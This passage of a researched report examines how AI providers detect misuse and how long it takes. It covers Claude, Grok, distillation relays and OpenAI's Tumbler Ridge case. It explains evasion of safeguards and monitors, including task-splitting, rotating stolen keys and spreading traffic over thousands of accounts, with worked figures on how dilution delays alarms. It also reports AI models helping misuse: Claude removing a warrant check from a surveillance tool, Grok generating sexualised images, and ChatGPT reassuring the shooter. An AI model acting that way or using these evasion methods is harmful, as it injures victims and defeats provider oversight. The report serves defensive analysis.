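Splitting a task also removes early warnings. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer (GTG-30006), and each refusal could have alerted the provider. The safeguards performed less consistently when the developer broke the work into ordinary web-development tasks and continued in later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so the effect of splitting can't be calculated.

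Hierarchical summarisation covers a single account's sessions together, which can reveal the user's purpose. But the Iranian developer used free accounts registered under 16 organisations, so summaries of each account would have covered only parts of the project until someone linked the accounts.

### Stolen keys

An API key is a password that a company's software uses to send requests to a model. If a thief uses the key, the provider's records show the company as the sender, and the company's own traffic makes the thief's requests harder to notice.

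The French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) collected and switched between keys that companies had accidentally left in public software packages. In a month of using Claude on stolen keys, the hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions.

An invented example shows how switching between stolen keys can delay detection. Suppose a thief makes 100 requests a day on a key whose owner makes 900, and a classifier flags 10% of the thief's requests and 1% of the owner's. Overall, 1.9% of the key's requests are flagged. By the delay formula in the previous section, an alarm would take about four days, compared with one day if the thief had a separate account. If the thief spreads the same 100 requests over ten such keys, the flag rate on each is only 1.1%, and a monitor that checks each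 key separately would need months.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters (GTG-50014), a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, used one victim's key for roughly three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed another company and continued an attack on a non-profit. Even for that key, the detection lag may not have been three weeks, because Anthropic doesn't say whether Anthropic, the key's owner or the thieves ended its use.

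The owner of a stolen key can look for extra use on its bill, and the provider can compare new requests with the key's past use. If a key has only ever served a shop's customer-service chatbot, a request to scan a political party's website should stand out. Both checks work less well when the thief uses each key only a little.

### Relays that mix many customers

A relay hides who is making the requests and how many each customer makes. The largest disclosed examples of relay use are distillation campaigns. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories that want to train their models on Claude's answers have to reach it indirectly.

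Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One relay network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns. The largest, by operators linked to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

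Spreading the traffic over thousands of accounts can make each one look ordinary. The last column of the table gives Anthropic's totals per account per day, assuming every account was active throughout.

| Traffic | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
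| Alibaba-linked, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | 282 |
| Alibaba-linked, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |

A programmer could easily make six or 26 requests a day, so a limit on each account's volume would have missed the activity in the first three rows. The rates in the last two rows are too high for a person typing, but not for a company's software.

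The provider has to compare accounts to recover the pattern. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic received tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Technical data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same activity on their own platforms.

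Some people use a relay without knowing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person, believing that Moonshot's Kimi model would analyse it. Banning Moonshot's fake accounts may stop Claude from answering the customer, but Anthropic has no account belonging to the customer to investigate, and the customer can keep using Kimi.

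### What the distillation cases reveal about the lag

The February disclosure gives no start date for any of the three campaigns, so it is unknown how long they ran before Anthropic detected them. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training, but MiniMax had made over 13 million exchanges by the time of the disclosure.

More is known about the Alibaba case. Anthropic told two US senators in a letter dated 10 June 2026 that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. If the campaign began on 22 April, Anthropic discovered it within 49 days. But 22 April could be just the earliest day to which Anthropic had traced it.

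The later count of 151 million exchanges overlaps with the letter's count of 28.8 million, which leaves at least 122 million that weren't in the letter. If they all took place after 5 June, the operators averaged about 2.2 million a day for the next eight weeks, more than three times their earlier rate, so Anthropic's discovery did little to stop them. If many of them took place in May, Anthropic's first count missed most of the campaign.

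All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check them. OpenAI, another competitor, has made similar accusations. In February, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot on 30 September.

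The accused companies have published little in reply. Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond in June either. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology. Anthropic later accused SenseTime too, in its September report.

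The Chinese government has also rejected similar claims by the United States. Chen and Li (2026) reported on 9 September, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, that the commerce ministry had called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate but objects to unauthorised, covert copying through fake accounts and stolen credentials, which the ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address. The ministry was responding to an advisory from US agencies, not to Anthropic's September report, which came out a day later.

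### Why a ban can restart the clock

When a provider bans an account, the evidence it collected stays attached to that account. If the same person opens another, the new account has no history, and any running score restarts at zero. If the provider deletes the old account's records after 30 days, it may have nothing left to compare with the new one.

One operator (GTG-54006) produced fake political news in Bangladesh in about 100 batches spread over 29 Claude accounts. That is an average of three or four batches per account, so a monitor that checks one account at a time would see little of the activity. However, the batches were a fixed size, which gave the accounts a shared pattern. Anthropic expects the operator to return and has built detections around this kind of behaviour. These should shorten the next delay unless the operator changes the program that makes the batches.

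When Anthropic banned their first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the Alibaba-linked operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool they had already prepared. The operator of the relay that served virologists was also back within days of a ban.

All three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February appear again in its September report. In February, Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It later counted over 23 million from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The February counts cover unstated periods, so these figures don't give a growth rate, but they show that Anthropic's bans hadn't kept either company out.

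Because users can return with new accounts, it is important to say whether a lag is measured per account or per actor, meaning the person or group behind the accounts. If a fraudster uses 29 accounts one after another and the provider catches each after three days, the lag per account is three days, but the fraudster has had access for 87 days.

The lag for the fraudster depends on when the provider recognised the fraud. If it did so at the first ban, the lag was three days, and for the other 84 days it knew about the fraud but couldn't keep the fraudster out. If it banned each account for minor spam and saw the connection only at the end, the lag was 87 days.

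An average over accounts can therefore be misleading. Suppose the provider's only other case is a hacker who used a single account unnoticed for 270 days. The average lag is then 12 days per account, but about 179 days per actor if the provider connected the fraudster's accounts only at the end. The fraudster's many quick bans lower the per-account average and make the provider look fast, even though both actors went unrecognised for months.

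A provider that published only the lag per account would look better each time it quickly caught a banned user who had come back. For a full picture, it would also need to report the time from each actor's first use of any account until the misuse was discovered, and the total time the actor had access. It can calculate these only for accounts it has linked to the same actor. The figures would still cover only one provider, so Moonshot's activity on Claude and on OpenAI's models, for example, would appear as two separate cases.

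The risk that banned users will return also affects when providers ban them. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious relay accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one, so it can act against them all together. This gives the organisation less chance to adapt, but it may leave some accounts active while investigators look for the rest. Waiting is harder to justify for fraud, where a few more days mean more victims, than for distillation, where they give a rival more training data.

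### What the countermeasures cost ordinary users

Linking accounts helps against most of these methods because it lets a provider carry evidence from one account to the next. But it can also link unrelated people by mistake, since those in the same office or university, or on the same VPN, can share a network address. Accounts on the same fraudulent relay may also serve different actors. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools, for example, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that treats a shared address or relay as proof of a shared identity could attribute misuse to the wrong company or ban a group of innocent customers. To avoid these errors, it needs several independent clues, and collecting them requires time and personal data.

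Identity checks make each new account harder to open, so they should most deter people who need dozens. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. In February, Anthropic also said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters exploited most often.

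These checks do little against stolen keys, because the real owner has already passed them. Criminals can also steal a verified identity. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 lured people to imitation websites, where they completed genuine identity checks for other online services. The criminal then took over their verified sessions.

An identity check requires honest users to hand over documents and perhaps wait for access. Some have no accepted documents, and a journalist or dissident may have good reason not to give a company their name. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most people, but it can't shorten the delay before the first alert, because the provider asks for documents only after that alert.

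Key scanning is easier on ordinary users. A provider could search public software for exposed keys, as the hacktivist did, and cancel any key it found before a thief used it. The owner's product might stop working until someone installed a new key, but the owner would probably prefer that to paying for a hacking campaign.

Scanning public software wouldn't have found the key that the ShinyHunters affiliates used, because they took it from systems they had broken into. Cancelling a stolen key may not help for long. In one scheme that Anthropic describes, criminals posed as sellers of cheap access to AI models and infected their customers' computers. When a victim's credentials stopped working, the malware collected the new ones.

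Providers can also share indicators, such as email and network addresses, to help each other recognize users one of them has banned. Anthropic shares such indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing works best against people who reuse the same addresses or software, and less well against a relay that can replace thousands of accounts. It also makes a false accusation more serious, because an innocent person could lose access to several services, and a successful appeal to one company might not restore access to the others.

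## When does a late discovery still prevent harm?

Discovering a campaign any time before it ends can prevent the harm still to come. With one-shot misuse, discovery helps only if the detection lag plus the response time is shorter than the lead time between the misuse and the harmful event. A provider that acts just an hour before the event can still prevent all of the harm.

### A simple model

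Suppose that detection lags follow an exponential distribution with an average of 14 days, which is an assumption and not an estimate of any provider's real lag. Suppose also that the provider responds as soon as it discovers the misuse, and that its response ends the harm. Under this distribution, misuse that has gone unnoticed for a month is as likely to be discovered tomorrow as misuse that began today.

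If *m* is the average lag and a campaign would do steady harm for *D* days, the average share of the harm that discovery prevents is

1 − (*m*/*D*) × (1 − e^(−*D*/*m*)).

A campaign planned to last 90 days runs for about 14 days on average before discovery, so it loses about 84% of its harm. For a single event with a lead time of *L* days, the chance that discovery comes in time is

1 − e^(−*L*/*m*).

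That is about 1% if the lead time is three hours and about 88% if it is 30 days.

| Length of campaign, or lead time of event | Campaign: share of harm prevented | Single event: chance of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.4% | 1% |
| 1 day | 3% | 7% |
| 7 days | 21% | 39% |
| 30 days | 59% | 88% |
| 90 days | 84% | 99.8% |

A single harmful event is easier to prevent than a campaign that takes the same amount of time, because all of the event's harm comes at the end. A provider has a much better chance of stopping a plot that takes three months to prepare than a fraud that is over in a week. Some violent attacks and most laboratory projects take long enough to prepare that a late discovery could still prevent harm.

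A slow response reduces these figures. If the provider always took ten days to act after discovery, it would prevent 73% of the 90-day campaign's harm instead of 84%. Its chance of preventing the event with a 30-day lead time would fall from 88% to 76%, and it would never prevent an event with a lead time under ten days.

Discovery also prevents more of the harm when most of it comes late in the campaign. If the harm from a 90-day campaign starts at zero and rises steadily, as in a fraud that keeps recruiting victims, discovery prevents about 95% of it. If the harm starts at its peak and falls steadily to zero, discovery prevents about 74%.

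The share of harm prevented in a long campaign depends almost entirely on the average discovery lag, but for fast events the average can be very misleading. If one provider discovers every case on day 14, and another discovers half its cases within minutes and the rest after 28 days, both have an average lag of about 14 days and prevent about 84% of the harm from a 90-day campaign. But only the second provider prevents any events with a three-hour lead time, and it prevents half of them. To judge how well a provider can stop fast misuse, we would need to know what share of cases it discovers within hours.

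### Break-ins that take hours

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) worked so fast that discovering their misuse days later would be too late to prevent the harm. Anthropic found that in one case they went from a single stolen developer token (a credential that gives software access to a system) to full control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. At an enterprise software company, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

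In the exponential model, a provider would prevent half of all three-hour break-ins with an average lag of about four hours and twenty minutes, and nine in ten with an average lag of 78 minutes. Both figures assume that the provider responds immediately. An alert that waited overnight for a reviewer would come too late, so only a system that can block requests or suspend an account automatically is likely to be fast enough.

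The three hours may understate the lead time, however, because they start from the stolen token, not from the first use of Claude. One affiliate, who used the name "frkoo", had a program that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. A second program collected credentials from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These programs supplied the credentials for most of frkoo's confirmed break-ins. If frkoo built them with Claude, Anthropic had a chance to notice the preparation well before the first break-in, but Anthropic doesn't say when that work began.

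A break-in can also lead to further harm. After getting into another software company, an affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. With an average lag of 14 days, discovery would prevent only about 5% of a 34-hour theft. But a warning two days later could still let an organisation cancel its tokens before anyone used them. Stolen personal data is harder to make safe. The affiliates took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. The victims could cancel their cards but couldn't as easily change their national identity numbers.

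A discovery that comes too late for one victim may still protect the next. The affiliates used one stolen key for three weeks. Discovery after the first week would have been too late for the company that lost the key, but perhaps early enough to protect the French retail chain they attacked with it.

Some attackers move through their targets too quickly for a late discovery to help much. The Russian-speaking criminal GTG-50020 attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, using the same method with small changes. If the attacks were evenly spaced, a discovery after two days would have spared about 15 companies. With an average lag of 14 days, discovery would be expected to spare only 13% of them, or about four companies.

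### Millions of images in nine days

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, a social network xAI also owned. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Dupré (2026), in *Live Coverage*, cites an analysis that found growing numbers of users getting such images on 20–22 December. Musk announced a new image-editing feature on 24 December.

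The surge came on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, counted from 29 December and included images of men and children. It estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

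xAI hardly needed a detection system to discover this, since the requests and images were public. On 2 January, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok put people in bikinis. By the next day, according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, Grok's account had posted: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The chatbot may have generated that post itself, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew. But Musk had responded to the controversy with a laughing emoji on 2 January, and on 3 January he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The detection lag was therefore at most about two weeks from the first reported images, and at most three days from the start of the surge.

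The response took longer than those three days. X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), and on 14 January it announced that Grok's X account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. If Grok made the 1.8 million images at an even rate, it made about 200,000 a day, and stopping it at the end of 3 January instead of 8 January would have prevented about a million. Dupré also cites a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on 5–6 January. At that rate, the earlier stop would have prevented about 800,000. At either rate, a better misuse classifier would have helped much less than switching off the feature once the company knew.

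Outsiders had supplied plenty of evidence before the first restriction. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. AI Forensics published the findings on 5 January in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). On the same day, the British regulator, Ofcom, gave X until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect users (Ofcom, 2026). The restriction to paying users came around that deadline, so outside pressure may have sped up the response.

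The restriction was late, but Conger and colleagues found that it significantly reduced the number of images. It is hard to say how many it prevented, because the craze might have faded anyway. It came too late for the people already in the pictures. Grok published each image soon after a user asked for it, so the lead time for each victim was close to zero, and only blocking the request could have prevented the harm. Deleting an image later stops more people from seeing it, but this was slow. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000, and 29 of them were still public on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

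The changes also left other ways to make the images, since Grok's separate app and website continued to produce sexual images of real people after 14 January. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still on the platform. The harm therefore continued after the response, contrary to the model's assumption.

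A check before the launch could have avoided the lag. European law requires X to assess the risks of its services, but Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In December 2026, nearly a year after the surge, the European Commission had still not decided its case.

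### What a provider can still do

Searching stored conversations can't undo the help a model has already given, but it can still prevent the planned event. Suppose a provider searches the past 30 days of records once a month, finds every plot and acts at once. It would prevent every event with a lead time of more than 30 days, half of those with 15 days, and less than 1% of those with three hours. Real searches miss some plots, so these figures are upper limits.

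When the search comes after the harm, the provider can still **warn the victims**. A victim that already knows about a break-in may not know everything the intruder did. The ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials and hidden entry points so they could get back in after the victim changed its passwords. The French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring the system from them would have infected it again. If an intruder used Claude for this work, the provider may find in its records what the victim needs to remove.

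For some victims, the warning may be the first sign that anything is wrong. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in bulk, switching off read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice. At least two of its targets were former high-level Ukrainian officials. People in sexualised images may also be unaware of them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) classed 22.7% of the targets in its sample of Grok conversations as private individuals. Someone without an X account could easily never see the image Grok had made from their photograph.

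Warnings are less useful once the misuser has got what they wanted. In the operation linked to the exiled opposition group MEK, Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, copied the activist's style and chatted with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. A warning would stop the contacts from revealing more, but the operators had already analysed nearly 52,000 messages and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

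Late discovery can also provide **evidence for the police**. The records may connect a false name to an internet address, a payment or a stolen file. For example, Frkoo exposed the address of one of their own servers and the credentials for several Telegram bots. An arrest could prevent crimes that an account ban would not, since the criminal can open another account or use another company's model. Anthropic says it worked with authorities, industry partners and victims on the ShinyHunters case, but it doesn't report any arrests.

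A case discovered too late can still help the provider improve its classifiers and catch the next one sooner. Alongside its investigations of weapons work, Anthropic launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. If such changes cut the average lag in the model from 14 days to seven, the chance of preventing an event with a one-week lead time would rise from 39% to 63%, and the share of harm prevented in a 90-day campaign would rise from 84% to 92%. The chance of preventing a three-hour break-in would rise only from about 1% to 2%. The gain also depends on the next misuser working in a similar way.

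**Tips to other companies** can stop parts of a scheme that the provider can't reach. The Chinese dating app studio (GTG-15001) used other companies' models to create profile pictures and suggest replies for the real people it had hired, so banning it from Claude left much of its system in place. Anthropic informed the other AI companies and told Apple and Google how the apps had passed their store reviews.

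The producer of fake political news in Bangladesh (GTG-54006) had a program that scheduled YouTube videos at least a month ahead. After Anthropic banned the accounts, videos already in the queue could have kept appearing for weeks. Only YouTube or the scheduling service could stop them, so it was important that Anthropic shared its findings with the video platforms.

A tip can also come early enough to matter for an event with a fixed date, such as an election. OpenAI's tip about Kenya helped Anthropic remove an account by August 2026, months before the election year of 2027, though the account was already attacking the opposition. In the Moldovan case, Anthropic disrupted the state media accounts at least two months after the vote, which was too late to affect the result but may have limited later propaganda.

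### When the harm no longer needs the model

The 84% in the simple model applies only if all the remaining harm depends on the provider's AI model. If only half of it does, discovery prevents 42%. In the dating app fraud, Claude wrote the messages from the invented people, so a ban would stop those messages at least until the studio found another model. But if someone has used a model to build a tool that works without it, banning them may not stop any of the harm.

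In Mali, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service (GTG-50027). The platform covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, infer secret meetings and alert its users when people on a watch list enter a given area.

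Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and civil society members, so a dossier could put its subject in serious danger.

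Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's design and programming work with Claude. It did not affect the installed platform, which runs on local computers with local AI models. The ban may make repairs and new features slower or more expensive, although the consultant could use another model for them.

Discovery is useful for a tool like this only until the customer can run it without the provider. Anthropic doesn't say when the consultant started or when the platform went into use, so we can't tell how close it came to stopping the project in time. Anthropic seems to have discovered the pilot platform of the surveillance company S2T (GTG-54009) early enough, since it found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of S2T's system against real targets.

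Other projects have left similar lasting tools. The group in Yemen kept its offline toolkit for simulating weapons. One of the Iranian surveillance units (GTG-34007) had already released a Firefox extension, built with Claude and disguised as a prayer-times utility, that collected people's identities from social networks. A Chinese researcher (GTG-17002) developed 12 versions of software for choosing which air defences to attack, and connected it to a model running on an internal network. Banning the researcher from Claude wouldn't delete the software or disable that model.

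Publishing the Mali case at least lets people there know that Lakana 360 exists. They could then use encrypted messages or a VPN, but the platform flags people who do.

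## What happened when chatbot users went on to commit violent attacks?

In the best-documented case, the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI discovered that the attacker was misusing ChatGPT about eight months before the attack. It banned her account but didn't tell the police, and it didn't notice that she had returned on a second account. In two other attacks that followed chatbot use, there is no sign that OpenAI knew anything beforehand.

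### Tumbler Ridge by date

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the secondary school before killing herself. She also wounded 27 people, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026).

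Most of what the public knows about Van Rootselaar's chats comes from lawsuits against OpenAI. On 8 December 2026, the education assistant's husband filed a 90-page complaint that quotes them at length. The plaintiffs chose the quotations, and no court has tested their claims. *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the relevant chats began in December 2024 with requests for stories about torturing and killing fictional characters. By May 2025, she was discussing attacks on real places. When she asked about security at West Edmonton Mall, ChatGPT refused and said it was ending the conversation, but then gave 67 more replies in the same thread. Days later, she described a plan to attack a high-rise in Calgary.

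According to a letter from an OpenAI vice president to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025. Staff reviewed it and had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her.

Van Rootselaar continued on a second account. Between June 2025 and the attack, she allegedly asked ChatGPT more than 100 questions about explosives and about modifying her guns, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). Her last exchange with it, about school shootings, was less than three hours before she attacked the school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It found the second account only once her name was public, and then gave the police that account too.

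The detection lag depends on which chats count as the start of misuse. It was about six months if misuse began with the violent stories in December 2024, and at most two months if it began with the chats involving real places in May 2025. May seems the better choice, because a request for violent fiction is weak evidence of a harmful purpose. The lag was short compared with the 225 to 254 days between OpenAI's ban of the account and the attack, but a ban from ChatGPT does not remove a user's access to guns.

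### The decision not to refer

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes an OpenAI statement that instead says "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". A believable plan with no date would be enough under the second wording but not the first. Mother Jones (2026) also gives the threshold as "credible and imminent".

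Requiring a threat to be imminent wastes much of the benefit of discovering it early. In June 2025 the attack was more than seven months away, so in hindsight it wasn't imminent. A provider that waits for a plan to become imminent also has to keep watching the user, but OpenAI had just banned her account, the one it was watching.

Her chats may have met even the stricter threshold, depending on which ones the reviewers read. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she had access to firearms, asked whether she should carry out a shooting at the mall, and later wrote that she was going to do it. If the reviewers saw those messages, they had a named target, a stated intention and a claim to have the means. In the letter, O'Leary defends the decision as based on what OpenAI "could see at that time", but does not describe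 the messages.

The plaintiffs claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account considered its user a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

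The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about who made the decision and why. In September 2026, 30 new lawsuits alleged that the team responsible for OpenAI's public relations, led by Chris Lehane, had overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim that Lehane was involved "absolutely false" and denied that public relations played any part, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). One of the complaints makes the allegation "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but doesn't claim to know it first-hand.

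The plaintiffs also argue that a referral would have forced OpenAI to hand over logs of ChatGPT's replies, which could expose the company to lawsuits. There is no public proof that this influenced OpenAI's decision. Still, any provider whose model has responded badly has the same conflict of interest when deciding whether to call the police.

### The undetected return

OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who open new accounts, but O'Leary acknowledged that it had missed Van Rootselaar's. According to court documents that NPR describes, she used the same device for both accounts. The complaint also alleges that she told ChatGPT on the new account that OpenAI had deactivated the old one for violent content. If both claims are true, OpenAI could have connected the accounts through either the device or her statement, without having to judge whether she meant the violent things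 she wrote.

If OpenAI had found the second account before the attack, it would have had another chance to refer her, with more evidence than it had in June. Reviewers would have known that she had come back after a ban for violent content and was asking about weapons. OpenAI didn't find the account until after the attack, a lag of perhaps close to eight months.

She may also have felt reassured because nobody contacted her after the first ban. ChatGPT allegedly told her this almost certainly meant OpenAI had only been enforcing its terms of service.

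It is unclear how much of her later planning OpenAI could have seen. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after she complained about the newer version and said she would switch to other AI tools. Only the companies behind those tools could have seen any planning she did with them. A second ban might also have sent her to a competitor, but the police could have followed up whichever tools she used.

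### What the chats could show

In hindsight, the messages that matter are easy to pick out from the thousands she exchanged with ChatGPT, but in June 2025 they were mixed with fiction and fantasy. The targets she is known to have named by then were a mall and a high-rise hundreds of kilometres from the school. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT later wrote scenes closely resembling the attack, but novelists and teenagers with no violent plans also ask for such scenes.

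OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These figures support OpenAI's case that ChatGPT often behaved properly, but they weaken any argument that her chats were hard to notice. The refusals would average about four a day if they were spread evenly from December 2024 to the attack. OpenAI hasn't said how many came before the first ban.

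The police had information that OpenAI lacked. NPR reports that they had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms from it. The plaintiffs argue that a referral might therefore have led the police to intervene. This is persuasive because officers could have combined the chats with what they already knew about her.

A referral might also have led only to another police visit. The police had already been worried enough to take guns away, but only temporarily. US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that she knew of the plan, talked with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed not to call the police. We can't know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, but it would have given the police more than seven months to try.

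### OpenAI's changes and the official response

In a letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI no longer requires a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat before it refers an account. Mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if that account were discovered today. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automatic systems use for violence.

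Some of these changes seem to have come before the attack. According to O'Leary, OpenAI began working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests late 2025. If the new criteria were in place by then, reviewing accounts already banned for violence again could have led OpenAI to refer Van Rootselaar before the attack. O'Leary doesn't mention a review. Providers have as much reason to search old records when they change their referral rules as when they introduce a new classifier.

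Canadian ministers had met OpenAI two days before the letter and called the meeting "disappointing" (*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. In September, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, condemned the company for leaving mediation with the victims and blamed its departure for the new lawsuits (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then filed its own suit against OpenAI (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

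Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Marple said the people who check the safety systems are the same people who make money from them.

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator had decided whether OpenAI should have called the police. The company faces 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California and has asked the judge to dismiss them all. The education assistant's husband compares OpenAI to psychotherapists, who can have a duty under California law to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. The judge has ordered the release of the chats over OpenAI's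 objections (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*), but that ruling concerned secrecy and did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Those documents might show what the reviewers saw and who, if anyone, overruled them.

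### Florida State University and a killing in Connecticut

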